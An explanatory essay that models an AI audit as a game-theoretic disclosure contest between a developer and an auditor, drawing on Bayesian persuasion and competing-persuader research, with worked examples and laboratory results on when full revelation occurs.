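# Does repeated disclosure between an AI developer and an auditor end in full revelation?

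## What game do a developer and an auditor play when they take turns disclosing?

Information design is the branch of game theory that studies how to influence a decision by choosing the evidence. The parties in its models cannot lie and do not pay anyone. They choose tests, and a decision-maker who understands where the results came from responds to them rationally. In the basic model, only one party chooses tests. *Long information design* (Koessler, Laclau and colleagues, 2022) studies two parties who want opposite things and can keep disclosing for as long as either wishes.

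An audit of an AI model can be a game between two players. The developer is the company that built the model and wants it left unrestricted. The auditor is an outside party that tests the model and, in the simplest version, wants it restricted. They take turns publishing test results until neither wants to add anything. The decision-maker (a regulator, a customer or a public body) then decides whether to restrict the model. Whether the exchange brings everything out depends on the rules, even though each side seems to have a reason to publish whatever the other would rather leave unpublished.

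The two parties in Koessler and colleagues' paper are sellers who hand out free samples or arrange product reviews, or lobbyists who control how informative a study for a policymaker will be. Their worked application has two camera makers competing for a photographer. They call the parties "designers" and the decision-maker the "agent". They do not write about AI, so treating a developer and an auditor as the designers is an interpretation, and it needs several assumptions that often fail in real audits.

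### The rules

The game concerns uncertain facts about the model, called properties, such as whether a safeguard holds up against misuse or whether the model has some dangerous skill. In the basic version, there are two unrelated properties, and the developer and the auditor can each test one of them. In a variant, both can test the same property. Nobody knows the truth about either property, and everyone, including the decision-maker, starts with the same probabilities. Below, "belief" means the probability that everyone assigns to a property given all the results published so far.

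Each move is a disclosure policy, meaning a test whose design and result are both public. The party announces the test and runs it, then everyone sees the result and revises the belief. A party can always stay silent by choosing an empty test, one whose results have the same probabilities whatever the truth is.

In the alternating version, the developer moves in the odd rounds and the auditor in the even ones. The game has no deadline and ends only when both parties disclose nothing in consecutive rounds, after which the decision-maker acts. If the developer discloses nothing in the first round, the auditor still has its turn and may publish something damaging. The developer then gets another turn and may now want to run a test of its own. If it does, the auditor gets another turn too. A party that passes can therefore still disclose later, as long as the other side keeps disclosing.

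Koessler and colleagues mostly work with a version in which both parties move at the same time and the game ends in the first round where both are silent. They show that this version and the turn-taking one give the parties the same expected payoffs. If disclosure never stops, the decision-maker acts on the limit that its belief approaches. This limit exists because no party can expect its next test to push the belief in a known direction, and a sequence of probabilities with this property, called a martingale, always converges.

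Tests are free, and both parties' payoffs depend only on the final beliefs, which determine what the decision-maker does. Whatever one party gains, the other loses. The value of the game is the developer's expected payoff when both play as well as they can.

### Beliefs, Bayes' rule and splittings

In a simple example, the only property in question is whether the model is dangerous, and everyone initially believes that it is with probability 0.3. The decision-maker considers restricting a safe model as bad as leaving a dangerous one unrestricted, and so restricts the model if the probability that it is dangerous is at least 0.5. The developer's payoff is the probability that the model is not restricted, and the auditor's is the probability that it is, so the two payoffs always add up to 1.

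The auditor now runs a test with two possible results, "alarm" and "clean". A dangerous model always sets off the alarm. A safe model sets it off with probability 3/7 and otherwise comes out clean. Among 1,000 models that look exactly like this one before the test, 300 are dangerous, and all of them set off the alarm. The other 700 are safe, and 300 of them set it off too. So half of the 600 models that set off the alarm are dangerous, and the 400 that come out clean are all safe.

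Bayes' rule is this count written as a formula. The belief after a result is the probability of getting that result from a dangerous model, weighted by the starting belief, divided by the overall probability of the result:

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{1\times 0.3}{1\times 0.3+\tfrac{3}{7}\times 0.7}=\frac{0.3}{0.6}=0.5$$

So before the test, everyone knows that the belief will fall to 0 with probability 0.4 and rise to 0.5 with probability 0.6. This distribution of possible later beliefs is called a splitting of the present belief. Its average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the present belief. The same holds for every test, because if people expected a test to make them more worried on average, they should already be more worried.

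The reverse is also true, and it does most of the work in the theory. Take any spread of beliefs whose average is the present belief, and some test produces it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, prove this with a recipe. Write $\mu_0$ for the starting belief, and suppose that a belief $\mu$ is to come about with probability $\tau(\mu)$. Create one test result for that belief, and let the result occur, when the truth is $\omega$, with probability

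$$\frac{\mu(\omega)\,\tau(\mu)}{\mu_0(\omega)}$$

For the alarm on a safe model, the recipe gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, which is the 3/7 above. We can therefore ignore the details of tests and let each party choose a splitting directly. The only constraint is that the splitting must average back to the present belief, at least when the party can run every conceivable test.

Splittings also explain why taking turns matters only when there are two parties. If one party runs a test and then, depending on the result, another, the final beliefs still average to the starting belief, so a single larger test could have produced them. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, notes that a prosecutor who goes back for more evidence after a first investigation could have built the whole plan into that investigation. A lone discloser therefore gains nothing from extra rounds, but when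 there is an opponent, they let each side react to results the other has produced.

### When only one party can disclose

Suppose first that the auditor has no tests. At a belief of 0.3, the decision-maker already leaves the model alone, and the developer gets 1, its maximum payoff. A weak test that kept every possible belief under 0.5 would not raise that payoff, and a stronger one could only lower it, so the developer stays silent.

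Suppose instead that only the auditor has tests. If it says nothing, the decision-maker never restricts. If it runs the alarm test above, the decision-maker restricts after every alarm, with probability 0.6, and the developer's payoff drops to 0.4. The auditor cannot do better than this. The decision-maker restricts only when its belief is at least 0.5, and beliefs cannot go below 0, so if it restricted with probability greater than 0.6, the average belief would exceed 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, when it must equal the prior of 0.3.

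The numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow's best-known example, with the auditor in the place of a prosecutor. A judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run but must report its full outcome. He picks one with a false-alarm rate of 3/7, and the judge convicts 60 per cent of the time, although she knows that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. She isn't fooled, because she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and each conviction is reasonable given what she has seen.

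Under full revelation, a test would separate dangerous from safe models without error. The belief would go to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 with probability 0.7, and the developer would get 0.7.

| What the decision-maker learns | Final belief | Chance of restriction | Developer's payoff | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer can disclose (it stays silent) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 70% |
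| Only the auditor can disclose | 0 (chance 0.4) or 0.5 (chance 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 70% |
| Full revelation | 0 (chance 0.7) or 1 (chance 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 100% |

Neither the developer nor the auditor would choose full revelation on its own. The auditor would lose by it because it wants restrictions rather than correct decisions. A perfect test would clear the 300 safe models that the alarm test leaves under suspicion, which would cut the chance of restriction from 0.6 to 0.3.

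As the last column shows, the decision-maker is right exactly as often with the auditor's test as without it, even though the test is informative and changes what happens to 600 models in 1,000. Without the test, the decision-maker wrongly leaves 300 dangerous models alone, and with it, wrongly restricts 300 safe ones. A decision-maker who feared dangerous models more than needless restrictions would prefer the outcome with the test, but would also set the threshold below 0.5, and the auditor would then redesign the test around the new threshold.

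### Concavification and convexification

Both one-party calculations are cases of a general construction. Let $u(p)$ be the developer's payoff if disclosure stops at belief $p$. In the example, $u(p)$ is 1 below 0.5 and 0 from 0.5 upwards, so its graph is a step down. Suppose a test moves the belief to one of two values, one below the present belief and one above it. The developer's expected payoff from the test is the height, at the present belief, of the straight line joining the points on the graph at those two values.

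The auditor looks for the lowest such line. Here it runs from the point (0, 1) to the point (0.5, 0), and at 0.3 its height is 0.4. Doing the same for every starting belief traces out the convexification of $u$, written vex $u$, which is the largest convex function that nowhere rises above $u$:

$$\operatorname{vex}u(p)=\begin{cases}1-2p & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ 0 & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

The developer looks for the highest line. The result is the concavification, cav $u$, the smallest concave function that nowhere falls below $u$:

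$$\operatorname{cav}u(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p<0.5\\ 2(1-p) & \text{if } p\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

At 0.3 the concavification equals $u$ itself, and this is the formal way of putting that the developer has no reason to disclose. It would have a reason if things looked worse. Starting from a belief of 0.6, silence means certain restriction, but a test that sends the belief to just under 0.5 most of the time, and to 1 otherwise, saves the model with a probability of nearly 0.8. (It has to be just under, since at exactly 0.5 the decision-maker restricts. The convention favours the auditor in the same way that Kamenica and Gentzkow's convention favours their prosecutor, and it shifts the payoffs by amounts as small as one likes.)

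With two properties, the payoff $u(p_1,p_2)$ depends on a belief about each. The developer can concavify $u$ in the belief about the property it tests, holding the other belief fixed, and the auditor can convexify $u$ in the belief about the property it tests. Each operation gives the payoff one party could secure if the other never disclosed anything.

Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns developed these tools between 1965 and 1968, in reports written under contract to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which wanted help with gradual disarmament. Few people read the reports until they were published as a book in 1995. Sylvain Sorin, who reviewed the book, recalled that in 1978 he saw the reports cited by code number but couldn't find them until a colleague gave him copies.

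Aumann and Maschler studied two players who repeatedly play the same game, where only one of them knows which of several possible games it is. According to *Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019), a main theme was that American forces would reveal their information by using it. The informed player can ignore what it knows, which gains it little, or act on it and reveal it to the opponent. Aumann and Maschler proved that in the long run this player can secure the concavification of what it would get by ignoring its knowledge, and no more. They also studied the case in which each side knows something the other does not, where one side concavifies and the other convexifies. The two-party disclosure game derives from that case.

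Kamenica and Gentzkow applied the same mathematics to a one-time decision. Forges warns against treating the two models as identical, and the difference matters for audits. Aumann and Maschler's player knows the truth from the start, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, like the developer and the auditor in the basic game, does not know it and only chooses the process that produces the evidence.

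### Disclosure can stop with questions still open

A stopping point is a set of beliefs at which neither party wishes to disclose more. Full revelation is always a stopping point because nothing remains to disclose, but even the simplest examples have stopping points short of it. When only the developer can disclose, it discloses nothing and the belief stays at 0.3. When only the auditor can, the exchange ends after a single alarm at a belief of 0.5, the most uncertain belief possible for a yes-or-no question. The auditor stops there because the decision-maker is about to restrict, and any further test could only put that outcome at risk.

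So the end of an exchange is evidence about what the parties want, and some facts may still be undisclosed. When both sides decline to add anything, a regulator learns that neither expects to gain from another test. In the one-party cases, the exchange ends because the party that would gain from going on has no test to run. After the auditor's alarm, the developer stands to get 0, so it would want almost any further evidence on the same question.

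### What an audit would have to be like

The strongest assumption, for a developer, is that nobody knows the answer in advance, so a party's choice of test gives no hint about the truth. Developers usually test their own models before anyone else does. If a developer already knows the result, the game is different, because the developer's silence is also evidence.

The assumption that tests are public and verifiable has some real-world support. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to American prosecutors, whom the Supreme Court requires to hand over material evidence that favours the accused, and to clinical trials, whose designs researchers must register before enrolling patients. They also show that a weaker assumption is enough when there is one discloser. The discloser can see the result privately and withhold it without changing the outcomes, provided that everyone knows which test it ran and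 can check whatever it publishes. In an AI audit, it is probably harder to ensure that everyone knows which tests were run than to ensure that the published results are honest.

The unrestricted version of the game also lets each party run tests of any accuracy, including perfect ones. Most properties of an AI model have no perfect test. Kamenica handles this by redefining the uncertain fact as the result of the most informative test that anyone could run. The mathematics still works, but "dangerous" now means only "would fail the best available test", and full revelation provides no more information than that test can.

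Koessler and colleagues' main results may not apply to the example, because its payoff jumps at the fixed threshold for restriction. They prove those results for payoffs that vary continuously with beliefs. They extend the results to payoffs with jumps under extra conditions, which their own application to competing sellers meets. The figures of 1, 0.4 and 0.7 are unaffected because they follow from Bayes' rule alone.

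The game also assumes a decision-maker who shares the parties' starting belief, runs no tests, waits until both have finished disclosing, and updates without error. In the basic game the parties are strictly opposed, so the auditor wants the AI model restricted whether or not it is dangerous. Few auditors would describe their work that way, and parties whose interests partly coincide can reach a very different outcome, such as each staying quiet as long as the other does. Strict opposition fits best when the outside tester is a competitor or a committed opponent of the model's release.

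## Is everything revealed when both can test the same property?

Usually it is. In the example where only the auditor had tests, the exchange ended on an alarm because the developer had no test to reply with. In the next example, both parties can run any test of whether the model is dangerous, including a perfect one. The other rules stay the same, so the model is still restricted if the believed probability that it is dangerous is 0.5 or more.

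If disclosure stops at the starting belief of 0.3, the model is certain to go unrestricted. The auditor can do better with a perfect test, which has a 0.3 probability of finding the model dangerous. If disclosure stops at a belief of 0.6, the model is certain to be restricted, so the developer gains from a perfect test, which has a 0.4 probability of clearing it. At every belief strictly between 0 and 1, one of them gains from a perfect test, the auditor if the belief is below 0.5 and the developer if it is 0.5 or higher. Disclosure therefore stops only at 0 or 1, and the developer gets 0.7, its payoff under full revelation.

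The auditor does no better by opening with the alarm test, although that test limited the developer's payoff to 0.4 when the developer could not reply. With probability 0.4 the test comes out clean and the model stays unrestricted. With probability 0.6 it raises the alarm, and the belief rises to 0.5. The developer then replies with a perfect test, which clears half of these models. The developer's payoff is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as before.

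A slanted reply doesn't help the developer either. When the belief is 0.5, the developer could run a test that usually lowers it to 0.49 and otherwise raises it to 1. The belief falls to 0.49 with probability 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98, so the developer would almost always avoid restriction if the exchange ended there. But the auditor can then run a perfect test, which clears the model with probability 0.51. The developer therefore avoids restriction with probability (0.5/0.51) × 0.51 = 0.5, the same as if it had run a perfect test itself.

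### Why the value is a straight line

Koessler and colleagues give a general argument for this. Write $v(p)$ for the value of the game at belief $p$. The developer can always open with a test, so $v(p)$ is at least the average of $v$ over the beliefs that any test might produce, which makes $v$ concave. The auditor can open with a test too, so $v(p)$ is also at most that average, which makes $v$ convex. Only a straight line is both. At 0 and 1 there is nothing left to disclose, so the line must pass through the developer's payoffs $u(0)=1$ and $u(1)=0$:

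$$v(p)=(1-p)\,u(0)+p\,u(1)=1-p$$

With more than two possible truths, the same reasoning gives

$$v(p)=\sum_{\omega}p(\omega)\,u(\omega)$$

where $u(\omega)$ is the developer's payoff when the decision-maker knows that the truth is $\omega$. The right-hand side is the expected payoff under full revelation.

Either party can publish a perfect test on its first turn. Beliefs average to where they started whatever the other party has already published, so a perfect test gives the developer an expected payoff of 0.7. The developer can therefore guarantee itself an expected payoff of at least 0.7, and the auditor can keep it from getting more than 0.7.

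Neither argument depends on the number of turns. Koessler and colleagues find the same value whether the parties move once each, both at once, or for as long as they like. Suppose the developer moves first and the auditor last. If the developer stays silent, the auditor runs its alarm test and the developer gets 0.4, so the developer does better to run the perfect test first. If the auditor moves first and the developer last, the developer gets 1 if the auditor stays silent, so the auditor runs the perfect test.

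### Other outcomes can pay the same

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Saying that full revelation is an equilibrium is a weak claim, because if both parties publish perfect tests at the same moment, neither can change what is revealed by withdrawing its own. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, point out that this is true even when every party would prefer to reveal as little as possible. Predicting full revelation therefore requires showing that no other equilibrium exists.

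In the running example with turn-taking, disclosure always ends in full revelation, because the parties stop only when the decision-maker's belief is 0 or 1. This depends on the decision-maker restricting at a belief of exactly 0.5. Suppose it tosses a coin there instead. Silence at 0.5 then gives the developer 0.5, the same as it would expect from a perfect test, or from a partial test followed by the auditor's perfect one. The auditor is also indifferent, so both are willing to stop. The auditor can therefore open with the alarm test, and after an alarm, which leaves the belief at 0.5, both can stay silent. The developer's expected payoff is still 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Both parties do as well as under full revelation, but the decision-maker is right only 70 per cent of the time instead of always.

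An uncertain threshold has the same effect as the artificial coin toss at one exact belief. If the parties don't know exactly how worried a regulator must be before it restricts, they expect the chance of restriction to rise gradually with the belief. The developer's payoff is then a falling curve instead of a step. If that curve starts above the line $1-p$ and ends below it, it must cross the line, and the crossing is a stopping point where the question is still unresolved.

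At 0.5, the developer refrains from running a slanted test only because it is certain that the auditor would respond to it. If the developer thought there was even a small chance that the auditor had run out of time or money, it would strictly prefer to run the test.

Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, remove the possibility of a reply altogether. In their game, the parties choose their tests at the same moment, once, and the errors in one test are unrelated to the errors in the other. With only two possible truths, they prove that every equilibrium reveals everything unless the parties are indifferent to all disclosure. It is enough that somebody cares. (They assume that payoffs don't oscillate endlessly as beliefs approach certainty, which rules out nothing of practical interest.)

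The reason is that if one side's test leaves any doubt, the other side can use a second test to shift the decision in its favor. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the auditor commissions its alarm test, which flags all 300 dangerous models and 300 safe ones. The developer can then commission a test that gives a reassuring result for every safe model and about 270 of the dangerous ones. Among models with both an alarm and a reassuring result, 270 are dangerous and 300 are safe, so the decision-maker's belief that any one of them is dangerous is below 0.5 and it doesn't restrict them. It restricts only the other 30 dangerous models, and the developer's payoff is 0.97.

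The auditor could respond by making its test stricter. If it cuts the false alarms to 21 safe models, the developer's test can still pass up to 20 dangerous ones, which gives the developer a payoff of 0.72. As long as enough false alarms remain for the developer to exploit, the developer gets more than 0.7, and the auditor would have done better with a perfect test. Ravindran and Cui's proof extends this reasoning to every kind of imperfect test a party might choose.

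The uniqueness result does not carry over to turn-taking. Ravindran and Cui also analyse a version in which the parties move in a fixed order. They show that for some preferences this version has equilibria that leave some information hidden, although the simultaneous game has none, which fits earlier work by Li and Norman on the order of senders. Gentzkow and Kamenica also warn that when parties move in sequence, each may stay quiet for fear of what its disclosure would provoke. For a repeated exchange between developer and auditor, the firm result is therefore that both parties get the payoffs that full revelation would give them. Whether the decision-maker also learns everything depends on whether there is an intermediate belief at which both parties are content to stop.

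### Distinctions that do not affect the decision

When a property has more than two possible values, part of it can also stay hidden simply because learning it would not change the decision. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the model is safe, a 20% chance that only experts could misuse it, and a 10% chance that anyone could. The decision-maker would restrict the model in either of the bad cases and leave it alone otherwise, so a test that separates safe models from the rest settles the decision. If the model fails, there is a one in three chance that anyone could misuse it, but neither party has any reason to find out more, because the decision-maker will restrict it either way.

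The outcome changes if the decision-maker has a third option, which is to withdraw the model entirely if misuse by anyone is the likelier of the two bad cases. The developer's payoff is 1 if the model stays unrestricted, 0.5 if it is restricted and 0 if it is withdrawn. After the same failed test, silence leads to restriction and a payoff of 0.5. The auditor can now gain by using a further perfect test to disclose which bad case holds. That test leads to withdrawal one time in three, which cuts the developer's expected payoff to 0.33.

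According to Ravindran and Cui, every equilibrium of the simultaneous game reveals everything exactly when payoffs are "globally nonlinear". The test for this takes two possible truths at a time and considers only beliefs that rule out all the others. If both parties' payoffs change in a straight line as the belief moves from one truth to the other, both are indifferent to further evidence about which is correct, and some equilibria leave that question open. If at least one party's payoff bends or jumps along the way, the question gets settled. Payoffs are globally nonlinear when every pair of possible truths has such a bend or jump.

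When a single decision-maker has a finite list of options and a clear best choice in each case, every equilibrium reveals everything if and only if each possible truth calls for a different decision. If two truths call for the same decision, the decision-maker may never learn which of them holds, but it still learns enough to decide as well as if it knew everything. In Ravindran and Cui's example, an oil lobby and an environmental lobby commission reports on whether the threat from climate change is low, medium or high. A politician who would pass a strong law against either a medium or a high threat may never find out which it is.

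That is enough for the politician, but perhaps not for anyone who later consults the same reports. The reports can give a regulator enough evidence to choose between two options without giving a customer the evidence it needs for a different decision.

A decision-making body can also end up worse off for knowing everything. Ravindran and Cui describe three voters choosing between two politicians. One voter always prefers the first politician. Each of the other two mildly prefers the first politician in one state of the world and strongly prefers the second in the other, but the states are swapped between them. When the state is uncertain, both vote for the second politician, and he wins. Once the state is known, one of them switches, so the first politician wins in either state. The rival politicians reveal everything in every equilibrium, even though a majority of the voters would have preferred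 them not to.

### When interests are not strictly opposed

Full revelation depends heavily on strict opposition, which leaves the parties nothing to gain from agreeing to withhold information. Ravindran and Cui show that as preferences approach strict opposition, the information in every equilibrium approaches full revelation, provided that the payoffs meet their condition in the limit. They do not claim the same for parties with substantial common interests.

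Gentzkow and Kamenica allow the parties to have any preferences, and show that competition can reveal less than collusion would. In their example, two drug companies each know that their own drug has a 0.2 chance of working well for a given consumer. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if that drug is more likely than not to work well. If neither company publishes a trial, each sells to 25 per cent of consumers. If one publishes, its share falls to 20 per cent and its rival's rises to 40. If both publish, each gets 34 per cent. So neither company will publish alone, even though both would gain if they published together.

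Full revelation fails because each company can test only its own drug. If each could also run trials on its rival's, it would willingly publish them, and full revelation would become an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition called Blackwell-connectedness, after the statistician David Blackwell. It holds if, whatever the others disclose, each party can produce on its own any more informative outcome that the parties could have reached together. They prove that collusion can never be more informative than competition, whatever the parties want, if and only if this condition holds. The proof that the condition is sufficient is short. If collusion revealed more, at least one party would have to prefer the collusive outcome, and that party could produce it alone by disclosing the difference.

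When the developer and auditor are strictly opposed, the comparison with collusion is uninformative because every outcome gives them the same total. A second result in the same paper is more useful. If the condition holds and all parties can run the same tests, an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when no party would prefer a more informative one. In the running example, any outcome that leaves the belief between 0 and 1 fails this check. Ravindran and Cui's independent tests do not meet the condition, because a party cannot choose how its errors correlate with its opponent's, so their theorem needed a separate proof.

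Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that the parties move simultaneously, know nothing in advance, pay nothing for tests, publish every result and cannot obscure a rival's evidence with useless material. Their companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), relaxes the assumption that every result is published. Each party sees its results privately and then decides what verifiable information to pass on, and more competition still tends to reveal more information. Costs are a greater threat to full revelation. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, each party may disclose less because it expects the other to disclose, and an additional party can leave the decision-maker worse off. Serious tests of AI models are rarely free, so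 this objection applies directly to audits.

Parties with some common ground may also find outcomes they both prefer to full revelation. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) study several parties with arbitrary preferences who commit to disclosure policies at the same time. Full revelation of the best decision is an equilibrium under fairly weak conditions, but it need not be the only one. Using a neural network to search for alternatives, they found outcomes that were better for all the disclosing parties and from which none could gain by slightly changing its policy. These may not be full equilibria, since a party might still gain from a larger change, but an auditor who depends on the developer's goodwill could be tempted by such an outcome.

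### Do people behave this way?

Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, tested the prediction on 197 students at the University of Arizona, using numbers close to those of the running example. A computer drew one ball from a box of three red and seven blue, and a student acting as receiver earned money for guessing its colour correctly. In one treatment, a single sender earned money whenever the receiver guessed red, like an auditor who wants restriction. The other treatment added a second sender, who earned money when the receiver guessed blue. This sender moved after the first and could see the first sender's test and its result.

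Each sender chose a perfect detector, a slanted one or none. The first sender's slanted detector always identified a red ball, but also reported red for 20 per cent of blue ones. The second sender's slanted detector always identified a blue ball, but also reported blue for 20 per cent of red ones. Students kept their roles for 30 paid rounds, with new partners drawn at random each round.

A lone sender should choose the slanted detector, which persuades the receiver to guess red 44 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the perfect one. When an opponent can reply, the first sender should switch to the perfect detector. If it uses the slanted one and reports red, the second sender can answer with its own slanted detector. Two conflicting reports cancel out, so the receiver's belief in red returns to 0.3 and the receiver should guess blue. This cuts the first sender's expected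 earnings from 60 units to 48.

Wu and Ye measured information by how often a receiver who reasoned perfectly would guess correctly from the published results. The rate was 87.9 per cent with one sender and 95.6 per cent with two, so competition closed a little over 60 per cent of the gap to full information. The receivers' actual success rate rose from 86 to 93 per cent. The remaining gap to full information did not shrink with practice, as the measure for two senders was 95.4 per cent in the last ten rounds.

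| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible rate of correct guesses | 87.9% | 95.6% |
| Actual rate of correct guesses | 86% | 93% |
| First sender chose the perfect detector | 25% | 34% |
| First sender chose the slanted detector | 66% | 48% |
| First sender chose no detector | 9% | 17% |

Wu and Ye attribute 73 per cent of the added information to the second sender's own results rather than to the mechanism in the theory, in which the first sender reveals everything for fear of a reply. First senders chose the perfect detector only about a third of the time, which was not a statistically significant increase over lone senders. When Wu and Ye left out students who often chose no detector, and who may have misunderstood the game, the second sender's share fell to half. The abstract of the published version, *Competition in persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2023), however, reports that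 first senders used the perfect detector more often when they faced an opponent, and it confirms that competition fell short of full information.

The threat of a reply was weaker in the laboratory than in theory. After a slanted report of red, the second sender chose the best reply only 56 per cent of the time, and in 14 per cent of cases did not test at all. Receivers who saw two conflicting slanted reports guessed blue, as they should have, 77 per cent of the time. As a result, first senders earned about as much from the slanted detector as from the perfect one. Wu and Ye reproduced much of this pattern with a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when they stand to lose more. In that model the slanted detector becomes the first sender's better choice, because the first sender expects others to make mistakes.

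In other experiments, competing senders use messages instead of tests. *Welfare in Experimental News Markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2022) also compares one sender with two opposed ones, but its senders already know the facts and can misreport them at a cost. In an experiment presented at Caltech's *Linde Institute/Social and Information Sciences Laboratory (SISL) Seminar*, senders could say anything at no cost. Competition brought out nearly enough information for full revelation, but receivers often failed to combine the messages when no sender was clearly trustworthy. Wu and Ye's receivers did much better, perhaps because they knew exactly how each detector could err.

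Wu and Ye's students each moved only once, so there was no third turn. After two conflicting slanted reports, the first sender is about to lose, and under the rules of the long game it would want to run the perfect detector. The experiment cannot show whether people would run it, or whether their opponents would disclose more at the start because they expected this.

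## Where does disclosure stop when each controls evidence about a different property?

Disclosure usually stops before everything is known. When both parties can test the same property, either can settle the question alone by publishing a perfect test. When each can test only its own property, neither can reveal the other's evidence, and each must consider how the other will reply before publishing anything. Koessler and colleagues solve this version of the game in general. If the parties can run any test they like, there is an equilibrium in which at most one of them discloses anything, in a single round, and the rest stays hidden.

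### Two unrelated claims

Their camera example, recast here as an audit, shows how this happens. The developer claims that the model's safeguard works, and the auditor claims that a reported flaw is real. Everyone initially gives the safeguard claim a probability of 0.5 and the flaw claim a probability of 0.4. Only the developer can test the safeguard, and only the auditor can test for the flaw. The two facts are unrelated, so evidence about one doesn't change the belief about the other, and both claims may be true or both false. Each party can run any test of its own claim, including a perfect one.

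When disclosure stops, the decision-maker has to back one claim, just as the photographer has to buy one camera. It gets 1 if the claim it backs is true and 0 otherwise, so it backs the likelier claim and tosses a coin if they are equally likely. The developer gets 1 if the decision-maker backs the safeguard claim and −1 if it backs the flaw claim, which makes a coin toss worth 0. (In the earlier examples the two parties' payoffs added up to 1. Here they add up to 0, which changes only the scale.)

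If both parties stay silent, the decision-maker backs the safeguard claim and the developer gets a payoff of 1, so the auditor has to act. Its best test raises the decision-maker's belief in the flaw to exactly 0.5 with probability 0.8 and lowers it to 0 with probability 0.2. Among 1,000 models that look like this one, 400 have the flaw. The test flags all 400, along with 400 of the 600 models without the flaw, and clears the other 200. Half of the 800 flagged models therefore have the flaw.

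After a flag, the two claims are equally likely and the decision-maker tosses a coin. After a clean result, it backs the safeguard claim. The developer's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and neither party discloses anything more.

The auditor settles for a tie because a more convincing test is more likely to refute its own claim, and even if the test puts that claim ahead, the developer can reply and sometimes catch up. Suppose the auditor runs a perfect test. With probability 0.6 it refutes the flaw claim, and the developer gets 1 by staying silent. With probability 0.4 it confirms the flaw, and the developer then runs a perfect test of its own. That test has an even chance of producing a tie, so the developer's expected payoff in that case is −0.5. Overall the developer expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, twice what it gets when the auditor aims for a tie.

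The developer has a similar reason not to break a tie at 0.5. If it ran a perfect test, half of the time the test would confirm the safeguard. The auditor would then run a perfect test too and restore the tie half of the time, leaving the developer with an expected payoff of 0.5. If the developer's test instead showed that the safeguard fails, the auditor would win by saying nothing. The average of 0.5 and −1 is −0.25, so the developer prefers the coin toss.

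| What the parties disclose | Developer's payoff | Decision-maker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| What they choose to in the long game | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Everything | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The decision-maker gains nothing from the exchange. The belief in the flaw never rises above 0.5, so backing the safeguard claim is always at least as good as backing the flaw claim, and the decision-maker would do equally well if it ignored the auditor's test. With full information, it would go wrong only when both claims were false, which has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

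The auditor would also prefer full revelation, because that would cut the developer's payoff from 0.2 to 0.1. But the auditor can't bring it about by publishing all its evidence. If the auditor's perfect test refuted the flaw claim, the developer would be sure of winning and would withhold its own evidence.

For other starting beliefs, write $p_1$ for the belief in the developer's claim and $p_2$ for the belief in the auditor's. Unless both are zero, the value is

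$$v(p_1,p_2)=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\max(p_1,p_2)}$$

When the developer's claim is more likely than the auditor's, this value is the probability that the auditor's test refutes the auditor's own claim rather than making it as likely as the developer's. If the developer's claim has probability 0.9 and the auditor's has 0.1, the test makes them equally likely one time in nine, so the value is 8/9. When the claims start out equally likely, neither side discloses anything. If both have probability 0.5, the decision-maker's payoff is 0.5, although full revelation would give 0.75.

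Koessler and colleagues show that, whatever the starting beliefs, the decision-maker does no better than if no one disclosed anything. They note that Whitmeyer independently studied a version with a fixed horizon and a sequence of buyers in 2020, and that his solution approaches theirs as the horizon grows and the sellers become more patient. Their result depends on unlimited opportunities to reply, and the decision-maker does better in some exchanges with a fixed number of turns.

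### The Mertens–Zamir function

At every pair of beliefs, the general solution compares $u(p_1,p_2)$, the developer's payoff if disclosure stops there, with $v(p_1,p_2)$, the value of the game that starts there. The rules determine $u$ directly. To find $v$, Koessler and colleagues look for a function that satisfies

$$v=\operatorname{cav}_{p_1}\min(u,v)=\operatorname{vex}_{p_2}\max(u,v)$$

where the subscripts show which belief each party can move. This is the Mertens–Zamir function, named after two game theorists who introduced it for a different purpose in 1971.

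The part with $\min(u,v)$ describes the developer's problem. At any beliefs the developer's test leads to, the auditor may stop, which gives the developer $u$, or continue, which gives it an expected payoff of $v$. A cautious developer assumes it will get the smaller of the two. It picks the test of its own property that maximizes the expected value of this smaller payoff, and that maximum must equal $v$.

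The part with $\max(u,v)$ describes the auditor's problem. A higher payoff for the developer is worse for the auditor, so a cautious auditor assumes the developer will get the larger of $u$ and $v$. It picks the test that minimizes the developer's expected payoff under this assumption, and that minimum must also equal $v$.

The definition is circular, since $v$ appears on both sides, but a candidate for $v$ is easy to check. In the two-claim example, suppose the belief in the safeguard stays at 0.5 while the belief in the flaw varies. When the belief in the flaw is below 0.5, the developer would win if disclosure stopped, so the larger of $u$ and $v$ is 1. At 0.5 it is 0. Above 0.5, the developer would lose if disclosure stopped, so $v$ is the larger and falls gradually to −0.5. The auditor's best line under this graph runs from a height of 1 at a belief of 0 to a height of 0 at a belief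 of 0.5, so its height at 0.4 is 0.2.

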